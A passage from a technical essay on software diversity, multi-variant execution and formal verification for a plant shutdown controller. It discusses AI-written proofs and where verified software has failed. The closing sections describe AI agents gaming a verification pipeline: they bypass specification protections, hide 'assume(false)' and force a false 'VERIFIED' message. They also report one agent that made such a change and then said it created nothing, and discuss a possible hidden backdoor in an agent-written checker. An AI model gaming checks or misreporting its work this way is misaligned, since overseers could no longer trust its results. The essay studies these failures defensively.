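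Security flaws recur across models too. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave three AI assistants the same three office-automation tasks. Of the 17 types of weakness in the nine resulting scripts, nine appeared in code from all three assistants and 14 in code from at least two. The study was small, and the scripts were reviewed by another AI tool, which reported its maximum of five findings for every script. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found larger differences between models, each of which had its own characteristic flaws. These differences strengthen the case for mixing models, but they also let an attacker who knows which model wrote a program predict where it is weak.

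### An attacker needs one shared failure

All the reliability gains above are averages over test inputs that no attacker chose. An attacker can keep our relief valve closed with just one input on which a majority of the channels fail in the same harmful way.

Suppose versions A and B each fail on one input in 10,000, and both fail on one in a billion. Independent versions would fail together on one in 100 million, ten times as often as this pair. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of finding no joint failure. But the blind search described earlier, at 10,000 trials a second, would find an input that defeats both versions in about 28 hours on average.

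A guided search is much faster. The attacker first looks for an input that defeats A, which takes about 10,000 trials. If all of A's failures share a recognisable feature, such as a pressure rise above a certain speed, the attacker can then try only inputs with that feature. One in 100,000 of these also defeats B, so the whole search takes about 110,000 trials, or 11 seconds.

The 11,844 groups that never failed in the 2026 experiment could have the same weakness. A million tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. At a rate of 3 in a million, even a blind search at 10,000 trials a second would find a failure in about half a minute. An attacker could also skip much of the search by asking the same AI models to write a few dozen versions of the program and studying the mistakes that recur. The circle mistake appeared in more than a third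 of the programs, so an attacker would very likely notice it.

Ron and colleagues counted a group's vote as a failure whenever two members were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. This rule may overstate the danger for a program with many possible outputs, because an attacker usually wants a particular one. The rule makes no difference for a shutdown controller, because two channels that wrongly keep the valve closed give the same wrong answer.

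### Where differences help the defender

Taking over the channels is harder than misleading them. An exploit for a memory error depends on details such as where a program stores its data, and an exploit for one version will often crash another. If each channel takes three weeks of separate work, controlling two of three channels takes six weeks, compared with just over three weeks if the channels were identical. The attacker must also avoid setting off an alarm on the first channel while working on the second.

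Using different software in each copy makes an attacker do more work only where the software differs. Three teams may write separate shutdown programs but run them all on the same purchased networking software, so all three systems share its flaws.

Replicas also share the software that lets them agree with each other, and one bug in it could let an attacker control them all. Vogel, Berger and Kapitza (2026), in *PatchyBFT*, used several AI models to rewrite up to 65% of the code in three such protocols, then tested whether the new code still behaved correctly and whether the compiled programs differed. The models also repaired three known flaws without any hint that they existed, including one that would have let a hostile replica impersonate others. Vogel and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether different models produce code with fully independent faults, so they measure differences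 in the code instead. The circle mistake shows that very different code can still share faults, since programs in Pascal and Rust failed on the same inputs.

Defenders can also deliberately choose parts with different weaknesses, which Littlewood and Strigini call "tailored diversity". Suppose a plant wants two intrusion detectors, and the pair misses an attack only if both do. Detector A is good at detecting familiar attacks, and B is better at detecting new ones. If misses are independent within each type of attack, the pairs compare as follows.

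| Detectors | Familiar attacks missed | New attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5% | 90% |
| B alone | 40% | 20% |
| A and another detector like A | 0.25% | 81% |
| A and B | 2% | 18% |

If nine attacks in ten are familiar, A and B together miss 3.6% of attacks, while two detectors like A miss 8.3%. A buyer who ranked detectors by their averages would still choose two like A, because A alone misses 13.5% and B alone misses 38%. Combining A and B also limits what an attacker can gain by switching entirely to new attacks, which get past both detectors 18% of the time instead of 81%. This calculation needs results for each type of attack, and published tests of detectors often give only an average. A second detector will also add false alarms.

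### Variants that cannot share an exploit

Engineers can only guess which faults two separately developed versions share. Many operating systems instead randomise a program's memory layout, so an attacker doesn't know where its code and data are. This protection depends on keeping the layout secret. If a program can start at any of 65,536 positions and returns to the same one after each crash, an attacker needs about 33,000 guesses on average. A second flaw that reveals a single address may make guessing unnecessary.

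*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defence that doesn't depend on a secret. The system automatically makes two variants of one program and sends every input to both, while a monitor compares their behaviour. In one scheme, the first variant can use only memory addresses that begin with a 0 bit, and the second only addresses that begin with a 1. Many exploits make a program use an address supplied by the attacker. Since both variants receive the same address, it is invalid in one of them. That variant crashes, and the monitor stops the other before it can send or store anything. Knowing everything about both variants or searching for longer doesn't help the attacker, because no address is valid in both.

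The second scheme tags every instruction, using a different tag for each variant. Each variant runs only instructions that carry its own tag, so code that an attacker injects can run in at most one variant.

| What the attack does | Different addresses | Different instruction tags |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a complete memory address | Stopped | Not covered |
| Injects complete new instructions | Not covered | Stopped |
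| Runs code that the program already contains | Stopped if it supplies a complete address | Not covered |
| Overwrites data at a known distance from other data | Not covered | Not covered |
| Exploits a logic error, such as the noise filter | Not covered | Not covered |

This protection assumes that the attacker supplies a complete address. An attacker who overwrites only the last part of an existing address leaves its first bit unchanged, so the result may be valid in both variants. Using the two schemes together also takes three variants, because putting both differences into a single pair could weaken each protection. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, extended the approach to attacks that corrupt a program's data. Its variants represent the same data differently.

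The variants must behave identically when nobody is attacking. Cox and colleagues' first prototype ran the variants on separate machines, and a web page that included the time could cause a false alarm. *Diagnosing and Neutralizing Address-Sensitive Behavior in Multi-Variant Execution Systems* (Schelfhout, Jacobs and colleagues) deals with programs whose ordinary behaviour depends on memory addresses, which necessarily differ between variants. An attacker may also be able to put the variants into different states, then send an input that compromises one while the other handles it harmlessly.

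Running everything twice takes a lot of computing power. On a busy web server, the scheme with different addresses cut the data served per second by 48%. Vinck, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, say that such systems have had little or no use in practice, partly because of this overhead. They duplicate only the riskiest parts of a program, though switching between one copy and several can take up the computing time this saves. The method may suit small controllers better. *Divergent Multi-Version Execution (DME)* (2026) describes a version that fits in 8 kilobytes of memory. Because its replicas are laid out differently, the system is guaranteed to detect a disturbance that makes them all jump ahead in their programs by the same amount, provided the jump is large enough.

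Most of these systems respond to an attack by stopping. Cox and colleagues count that as a success, because an outage is better than a takeover. Stopping suits our plant, where shutdown is the safe state, although an attacker can keep halting production by sending the same exploit every day. An aircraft in flight cannot stop its controls. Rösti, Volckaert and colleagues have since worked on a system that keeps running after its variants disagree.

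The guarantees also depend on a trusted computing base, which is everything assumed to be correct without proof. Here it includes the monitor, the shared parts of the operating system and the tool that makes the variants, and Vinck and colleagues add the hardware. The variants also do not protect against an intruder who changes the trip point in the original program, because the tool copies the change into all of them.

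## What a formal proof guarantees

The program variants described above stop certain exploits however long an attacker searches. Formal verification can give the same kind of guarantee about a single program, and for many more properties. Every such result has this form:

If the assumptions hold, then every behaviour of the model meets the specification.

A behaviour is one complete run of the program, including its inputs, outputs and all the steps in between. The model is a mathematical description of the program and of whatever it runs on. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

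A proof covers every input in the model, however rare, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tried. For the proved property, θ(x) is zero everywhere, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the inputs or searching faster. If someone breaks the property on the real system, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false. An attacker therefore has to make an assumption fail or do harm that the specification permits.

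### A bounds check

Suppose our controller stores incoming data in a buffer, an area of memory 100 bytes long. Each message supplies some data, its length n, and the position s at which to store it. Before copying the data, the program checks that

s + n ≤ 100

and rejects the message otherwise. The specification is that the program never writes outside the buffer. To prove this, an engineer has to establish a statement called a proof obligation: for every s and n that pass the check, the bytes from s to s + n − 1 all lie inside the buffer.

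That is true for ordinary whole numbers, but the computer holds s and n in 64 bits, and its sums wrap around to zero at 2⁶⁴, much as OpenBSD's did at a smaller number. If s is 2⁶⁴ − 10 and n is 20, the computed sum is 10. The message passes the check, and the program starts writing 10 bytes before the buffer. The obligation is false, so the proof fails. Random testing would almost never reveal this, because only about one pair of values in 180 million billion triggers it. At 10,000 tests a second, finding such a pair would take about 580,000 years.

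A correct program checks that n ≤ 100 and then that s ≤ 100 − n. Since n is at most 100, the subtraction cannot go below zero, and adding n to both sides gives s + n ≤ 100 without wrapping. This two-line argument covers all 2¹²⁸ pairs of values.

The theorem is only about where the data goes. An intruder could send a message of an acceptable size that changes the trip point from 2.6 bar to 26 bar, and the program would still meet its specification. A program that rejected every message would meet it too. The theorem assumes that the buffer is 100 bytes long, that nothing changes n between the check and the copy, that the compiler translates the program correctly, and that the processor works. The compiler, the processor and the proof checker are part of the trusted computing base, because an error in any of them could make the conclusion false.

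### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that needs full control of the processor. It keeps applications separate and controls what each may access. Its developers completed the main proof in 2009 using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

The seL4 developers linked several proofs into a chain. They proved that the kernel's specification prevents one application from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or learning its secrets without authorisation. They also proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, and that the machine code does only what the C code allows. Any property that holds for every behaviour of the specification, such as never changing data without permission, therefore holds for the machine code too. The proofs also rule out buffer overflows and many other common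 programming errors.

Not every processor and configuration has the whole chain, and someone still has to set the system up correctly. If an engineer gives two supposedly isolated applications write access to each other's memory, the kernel will faithfully allow it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what lies outside the proofs:

| Part of the system | Position in the proof |
|---|---|
| Most of the kernel's C code, about 10,000 lines | Proved |
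| Compiler and linker | Output checked on some processors, trusted on others |
| Assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm | Trusted |
| Start-up code, about 1,200 lines | Trusted |
| Processor and memory hardware | Trusted |
| Devices that access memory directly | Trusted, unless absent |
| Secrets leaking through timing | Not covered |
| Isabelle/HOL | Trusted, with a small core and a separate checker |

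Reviewers can concentrate on this short list, but attackers can too. The project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use, but small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code around it.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that designing and writing the kernel took two person-years and proving it correct took another 11. The team spent nine more on proof tools and methods, bringing the total for verification to the usual figure of 20 person-years. The proof is about 480,000 lines long.

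### A red team inside the helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The attackers, known as the red team, had the source code and all the design documents but could not physically touch the vehicles. Everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In the first six weeks, the team found serious vulnerabilities in every unmodified vehicle. They connected to a quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

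Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software had no memory errors and that it discarded any malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that any valid message that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller, ruling out software that simply discards every message. The red team spent another six weeks attacking it and could not get in.

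The next test also used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots. Its mission computer ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical software, including the code that communicates with the ground, and the other held ordinary Linux and a camera application, both unverified. The red team again failed to break in remotely. They also received root access to the Linux partition, which let them run any code they liked there, but after six weeks they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either vehicle.

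In one test, attackers inside the partition attacked the quadcopter while it was flying. They destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight-critical software. DARPA's *HACMS* describes a similar test on the Little Bird helicopter in flight with two pilots on board. The attackers could not get out of their partition, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

DARPA adds that nobody has successfully hacked the system since. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the programme with unprecedented security against many important classes of attack but says that vulnerabilities remained in the final systems. Some specifications didn't express what the designers wanted, which allowed an aircraft to cross its geofence, the boundary meant to confine it. DARPA had also put much of communications security out of scope.

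The tests are good evidence that the vehicles improved, because the same team had broken into all of them before, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can search much faster. If the red team had the same chance of finding a flaw every week, six weeks without finding one would give 95% confidence only that it takes at least two weeks on average. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about failure-free running, the vehicles would have even odds of surviving another six weeks. An AI system that did the work of 100 such teams would do six weeks of the team's searching in about 10 hours.

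The proof that one partition cannot interfere with the other doesn't weaken in this way. As long as its assumptions hold, even a tireless searcher cannot find a counterexample. The red team could usefully test only what lay outside the proof, such as whether engineers had configured the partitions properly, and a faster searcher would examine those things much more thoroughly.

### Proofs written by AI

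Few organisations could repeat the seL4 effort. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Proof-writing suits AI unusually well because mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that if a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. People need to review the theorem and its assumptions, but not the proof.

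Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest example so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude turned the fuzz tests, each of which exercises one entry point of a library, into specifications, so that a theorem covers every input up to a set size instead of only those a tester happened to generate. A typical theorem is that no such input can make a test program built from the library crash with a memory error.

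According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, the proofs cover 239 entry points, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. Claude also found bugs that had escaped testing for years, repaired them and proved properties of the repaired programs. One flaw in an image decoder appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, so finding it by fuzzing would take a lot of computation.

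These theorems are much narrower than seL4's. They cover programs that run one task at a time, with all their libraries built in, on a model of Linux. They don't cover longer inputs or parts of a library that the test programs never use. A library that returned a wrong answer without crashing could still satisfy a theorem about memory errors. The proofs concern machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But a controller with an Arm processor would need its own proof, even for the same source code, because it runs different machine code.

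Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so trust in the proof depends largely on the program that checks it. Mathematicians recently faced the same problem with a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in another proof language, Lean. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is diversity again, but here an attacker has to fool every checker with the same invalid proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers used have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original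 files contained malicious code. A company that receives proofs from a supplier it doesn't fully trust should do the same.

AI has also made stronger properties easier to prove. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. They proved that the code computes what the official standards require and never stops with an error. Early in the project, they needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM, a method of exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers. Now an AI agent writes and verifies a whole additional algorithm in about a week, and people review it in a few days. They don't present this as a measured gain from AI, because their tools also improved.

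One example of such a theorem is about a function, simplified from ML-KEM, that finds the remainder when x is divided by 3,329. The function avoids division, which is slow, by multiplying x by 1,290,168, dropping the last 32 binary digits to get the quotient, and subtracting 3,329 times the quotient from x. The theorem is that if x is less than 6,658, the function returns the correct remainder. Lean's automation proves the three things this requires, which are that the second multiplication doesn't overflow, that the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and that the result is right.

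The function works far beyond the limit of 6,658 on x, but at 2,173,836 the quotient is one too high and the subtraction goes below zero. Lean checks that every verified caller inside the library respects the limit, but Ho and colleagues have to trust outside programs to meet the conditions on the functions they call. They also trust the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and their own descriptions of special processor instructions. Their theorems don't cover secrets that leak through timing.

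The following table compares the new work with some of the projects that Fisher and colleagues list.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 person-years, plus 9 on tools |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt, which checks code before a browser runs it | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 person-years |
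| SymCrypt | 16,700 | 237,000, including specifications | 14 | Now about a week of agent time per new algorithm, plus review |

Proofs are still many times longer than programs, but people no longer have to write most of them.

Verified programs have usually been somewhat slower than ordinary ones. Sending a message between two applications took 227 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a similar unverified kernel. But Ho and colleagues report that their verified code is generally faster than the C code it replaces.

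Proofs also need maintenance, because a new version of the proof tool may fail on an old proof of correct code. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes giving an AI agent a seven-year-old proof that had stopped working. The agent repaired it in about an hour, though Ochem had expected the job to take several days. This is a single case, and Ochem runs products at AdaCore, which sells such tools. If it is typical, engineers who change a proved shutdown program could prove its theorem again well before finishing the 75 hours of simulated demands, though the current safety standard would still expect the tests.

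### Whether proof ends the race

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes verification cheap, security may no longer depend on racing to repair the next flaw. Galois sells verification and helped build the HACMS quadcopter, but the argument is strong. In Anderson's model, faster searching helps both sides equally. But a proof rules out every flaw of a certain kind, including those that would take a billion hours to find, so an attacker has no chance of finding one at any speed. A program without such flaws also doesn't need patches for them, which matters a great deal to a plant that can install fixes only every four years.

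Most systems have no such proof, and some would be hard to prove anything about. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that COBOL, an old business programming language, lacks the necessary tools. Programs that do several things at once are also hard to verify, and the version of seL4 for multiple processor cores remains unverified. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code because experts have to work out what it was meant to do. The 123 libraries show that this advice is out of date for simple properties such as memory safety, but it still applies to properties that depend on a program's purpose.

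Engineers don't have to verify all of a system's software, however. In HACMS, seL4 isolated unverified Linux from the flight controls. Our controller could run its purchased networking stack in one partition and the shutdown program in another. An attacker who exploited an undiscovered flaw in the stack would then control the stack but not the relief valve. But plant engineers need to reprogram the controller from their workstation, so the partitions have to let those messages through, and Triton's attackers used that route.

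A deeper problem is that a proof needs a specification. As the journalist Metz writes, someone must first define how an application should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that specifications and models are now the bottleneck because proofs have become easy to produce. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to describe a piece of software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this excellent bug-finding, but it doesn't establish that the software is correct. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A buyer should therefore ask for the theorem and its assumptions.

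This problem is more serious for some properties than for others. "Never write outside the buffer" means the same thing in an image decoder and a shutdown controller, so AI can apply it to hundreds of programs without understanding what they are for. Cryptographers can work from published standards. Ho and colleagues copied the one they used into Lean almost line by line, tested the result against official examples, and proved properties that any correct version must have, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

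The rules for a shutdown controller are specific to the plant. Suppose an engineer specifies that the valve must open within 2 seconds whenever two *filtered* readings reach 2.6 bar. The program with the faulty noise filter meets this specification, because the filter has discarded the fast rise before the rule applies. The specification should refer to the raw sensor readings. Whoever designed the filter might well make this mistake, so somebody else should write the rule. A reviewer is also more likely to notice a wrong word in a one-sentence rule than a wrong assumption somewhere in the program.

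## Flaws found in formally verified software

A proof checker would accept the theorem about filtered readings even though the relief valve would stay closed when the pressure rose too fast. People have found flaws of this and other kinds in real verified software since at least 2011. The flaws were in code that no proof covered, properties that nobody specified, incorrect specifications, and the unverified tools and runtimes that the proofs relied on.

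### Two early searches

A compiler bug can introduce a fault into a program whose source code is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) describes three years of looking for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. A valid program should give the same result whichever compiler translates it, so when two results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

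One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found errors in CompCert's front end, which reads the source code and had no proof at the time. It found none in the verified stages that optimise the program, although all the other compilers had bugs there. By early 2011, a development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong code, after about six years of processor time, according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). The comparison with other compilers is better evidence than the length of the search, which a thousand processors could repeat in about two days.

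Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several machines cooperate to provide one service. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which made servers crash or return incorrect results. They also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that the machines follow to cooperate, but found none. Faria (2017), discussing the study on a mailing list for safety engineers, quoted its finding that the bugs lay where verified parts meet other components. They were in the specifications, in the "shim layer" that connects the verified program to the operating system, and in supporting tools.

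Fonseca and colleagues contrasted this with the protocol bugs found in unverified systems. Jones (2017) replied to Faria that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other methods at the same cost. This is a good objection because a team that spent the same effort on testing and review might also have removed most protocol bugs. The objection is weaker now that AI has made proofs much cheaper, but the study doesn't settle the question.

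### Code that no proof covered

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer used AI in April 2026 to attack lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking agent, a Claude model, would not give up when it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, and added 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code.

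A 156-byte ZIP file could crash lean-zip. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data, and lean-zip's archive reader requests that much memory without checking whether the file is that long. If the recorded size is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the program runs out of memory and stops. The ordinary unzip program compares the two sizes first. The agents that built lean-zip had proved theorems about compression and decompression but none about the archive reader.

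The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence for lean-zip's theorems than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even one with no proofs, and the attacking agent credited Lean's type system for the result. Fuzzing would also have missed most wrong answers, as it did in Anthropic's test on logic bugs.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs. Nine of the 13 were in unverified code, and one of those nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, a firm in the same field that sells security audits, so it has a commercial interest in the findings, but the code is public and anyone can check them.

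Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) explains several of the nine. For example, hpke-rs gives each encrypted message a number that must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can let an eavesdropper recover the messages' contents. The library stored this number in 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. A service sending 1,000 messages a second under one key would reach that point in about 50 days. The library checked for this, but against a limit near 2⁹⁶, which a 32-bit number can never reach.

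Another flaw was in an unverified wrapper around a verified decryption routine. The routine correctly returns an error when someone has tampered with an encrypted message, but the wrapper crashed on any error, so a single tampered message was enough to stop the program. A programmer had already written the correct handling on the next line but had left it disabled.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen co-founder Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux. One made the library produce different keys from the same starting value on different Arm computers. Bhargavan had written a substitute routine for processors that lack certain instructions, but tested the library only on newer processors, which never ran the substitute.

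### Properties that nobody specified

One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would satisfy this theorem too. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker will send files that no compressor would produce.

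A distributed system can have a similar gap. Suppose a client asks a bank's servers to transfer £100, the reply gets lost, and the client asks again. If the specification requires only that all the servers process the same requests in the same order, they can all make the transfer twice without violating it. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the 2017 study, gives the guarantee that a request takes effect at most once as an example of what a specification may leave out.

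An attacker could also use such a gap deliberately. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a possible backdoor in software that AI agents had built and verified. Many verification tools turn the question "can this program break its rule?" into a logical formula and pass it to a solver, a program that looks for a solution. If the solver reports that no solution exists, the tool accepts the program as verified, so a wrong report produces a false proof. To guard against this, a solver can write a certificate, a list of small steps that justify its answer, and a much simpler program can check each step. Philipp's agents wrote and verified several of these checkers.

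One such checker is proved to accept a certificate only if the formula has no solution, so rejecting a certificate can never violate the theorem. A malicious agent could therefore write a checker that rejects valid certificates when it sees a secret trigger, or that copies everything it reads to an outsider, and the theorem could still be proved. Philipp argued this from the theorem and from what the project's other safeguards test, without building the backdoors. Only someone reviewing the specification could close the gap, for instance by also requiring the checker to accept every valid certificate.

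The rule for our relief valve has the same weakness. A program that opens the valve within 2 seconds at 2.6 bar, and also whenever it receives a secret message, satisfies the rule. Anyone who knows the message can halt production. Engineers could add a rule that the valve stays closed in all other circumstances, but each rule blocks only a harm that somebody thought of, and the program could still leak the plant's readings.

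### Specifications that were wrong

Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* described three mistakes, two in the specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. Kobeissi counts these among the four vulnerabilities in specification and proof code.

The simplest is a rounding error. ML-KEM compresses numbers by rounding them, and later expands them again. To expand a number x stored in d bits, a program calculates 3,329x / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round a division by adding half the divisor first, so the formula should be

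(3,329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

with any fraction dropped. The specification added 1,664 instead of 2^(d−1). That is half of 3,329, rounded down, and is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329. When d is 1, the specification therefore expands 0 to 1,664 / 2 = 832, although the right answer is 0. Symbolic Software says that the specification is wrong for every input at each setting ML-KEM uses, which slightly overstates the problem. When d is 11, the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

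The program used the correct formula, so users got correct results, and Bhargavan's statement was true in a narrow sense. But nobody could have proved that the program met this specification. The mismatch remained for about 18 months because Cryspen's build system accepted the proofs for the relevant module without checking them.

A mistake is more dangerous when the program and the specification share it, because the proof then succeeds. This seems to have happened with HACL*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Bhargavan, who worked on HACL*, reports that its developers twice found bugs in the specifications during nine years of use and had to change the code as well as the proofs.

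Contradictory assumptions are another hazard. If an engineer assumes that the sensors never read above 2.5 bar, the claim that the valve opens whenever they read 2.6 is trivially true, because that reading never occurs in the model. CertiK's *The Move Prover* gives an example from a tool for verifying blockchain programs. No run of the program could satisfy all the working assumptions, so the tool accepted a rule that can never be true. An optional setting makes the tool check for such contradictions, and engineers should probably always turn it on.

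### Tools, runtimes and proofs that nobody ran

The ZIP file that crashed lean-zip also revealed a more serious flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. If the data size listed in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read the entire file into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the faulty bounds check in our controller's buffer, but in code that the proofs assumed was correct. It affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. A proof about the archive reader's size check would have blocked this attack, but other Lean programs would have remained exposed.

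Solvers and proof checkers also contain mistakes. Philipp found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers by comparing their answers with those of other programs, including the new verified checkers. One of the defective checkers, drat-trim, reads a number that begins with zero in base 8, so it reads 010 as 8. Suppose a formula requires condition 8 to be true and condition 10 to be false, which is possible. If someone writes the second requirement as "−010", drat-trim reads it as requiring condition 8 to be false, finds a contradiction, and accepts a proof that no solution exists. Philipp also knew of three bugs in the current version of Verus, the verification tool used in the project, that let an ordinary program prove a false theorem.

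AI has made such bugs easier to find. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's code review with Claude also uncovered previously unknown flaws in the Rust compiler and the Linux eBPF verifier. Ho and colleagues had to trust the Rust compiler for their cryptographic proofs, and the eBPF verifier checks small programs before the kernel runs them.

Whether an attacker can exploit these flaws depends on what the attacker controls. Lean's runtime handles outside data while the program runs, so anyone who can send the program a file can attack it. A compiler or solver runs before the program is installed, so someone who can only send messages to our controller cannot trigger a compiler bug, though they may be able to exploit incorrect code that such a bug produced. But an untrusted supplier, or an AI agent that writes both the program and its proof, can search for an input that makes the tools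 accept something false.

Using a second tool is one defence. Arm, which designs processors, verifies its Realm Management Monitor, firmware that keeps protected programs separate from the operating system. *Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) describes how Arm verified the specification with one tool and checked the C code with another. The specification lists the conditions that must hold before and after each command. Wu and colleagues generated tests from these conditions, ran them through a different tool, and found violations that Arm then fixed. In slides on this work, Arm (2024) advises against trusting any single verification tool.

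Philipp's certificates are a more thorough defence because they remove the solver from the trusted computing base. The project verified 20 software packages, including the checkers, and certified all 3,726 solver answers. Certification took about as long as the original verification.

None of these tools helps if nobody runs it. The third mistake in libcrux was a lemma, or intermediate theorem, that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. This is false, since 12-bit numbers go up to 4,095, and someone had apparently copied it from a similar lemma about 1-bit numbers. Cryspen's build system skipped slow proofs by default, including this one, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned on the full check. Cryspen's status table listed the module as verified for correctness, but a comment at the top of the file described only a weaker check. The trusted computing base therefore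 includes the build scripts, since an error in them can make every proof in a module worthless.

### An attack on the verification process

In the same project, Philipp tested whether a dishonest agent could get a false result through the whole process. AI agents had written all the code and proofs, and a human had reviewed only the specifications. The plan was for other AI agents to attack the process freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so Philipp planted a fixed set of defects instead. The table shows how many the process accepted before Philipp's fixes.

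| What the attack targeted | Defects planted | Defects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A verified checker, with false certificates | 5 | 0 |
| The translation of programs into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Protection of the approved specifications | 3 | 2 |
| The ban on hidden assumptions | 4 | 2 |
| Detection of tests that test nothing | 7 | 7 |
| The code that prints the final verdict | 3 | 3 |

All 44 attacks on the checker and the translation failed, but 14 of the 17 attacks on the surrounding process succeeded. Most of the 39 translation attacks came from the project's own test suite, so the 44 failures are less independent evidence than they seem.

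The successful attacks were simple. The process stopped agents from changing an approved specification with a text editor but not with a shell command. It searched the code for "assume(false)", an instruction that makes any theorem provable, but missed it in a file with an unusual extension. Another change let a hidden setting replace the final message, so the verified checker printed "VERIFIED" for a certificate it had rejected. An AI agent had made this change before Philipp abandoned the original plan, and had reported that it created nothing.

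Kleppmann's argument that a proof checker will reject a nonsensical proof therefore holds only if the agent cannot change the theorem, add assumptions or alter the message that people read. Philipp's fixes stopped every planted defect, but Philipp acknowledges that they may not stop the next variant. The protections also run under the same computer account as the agents, so a determined agent could disable them.

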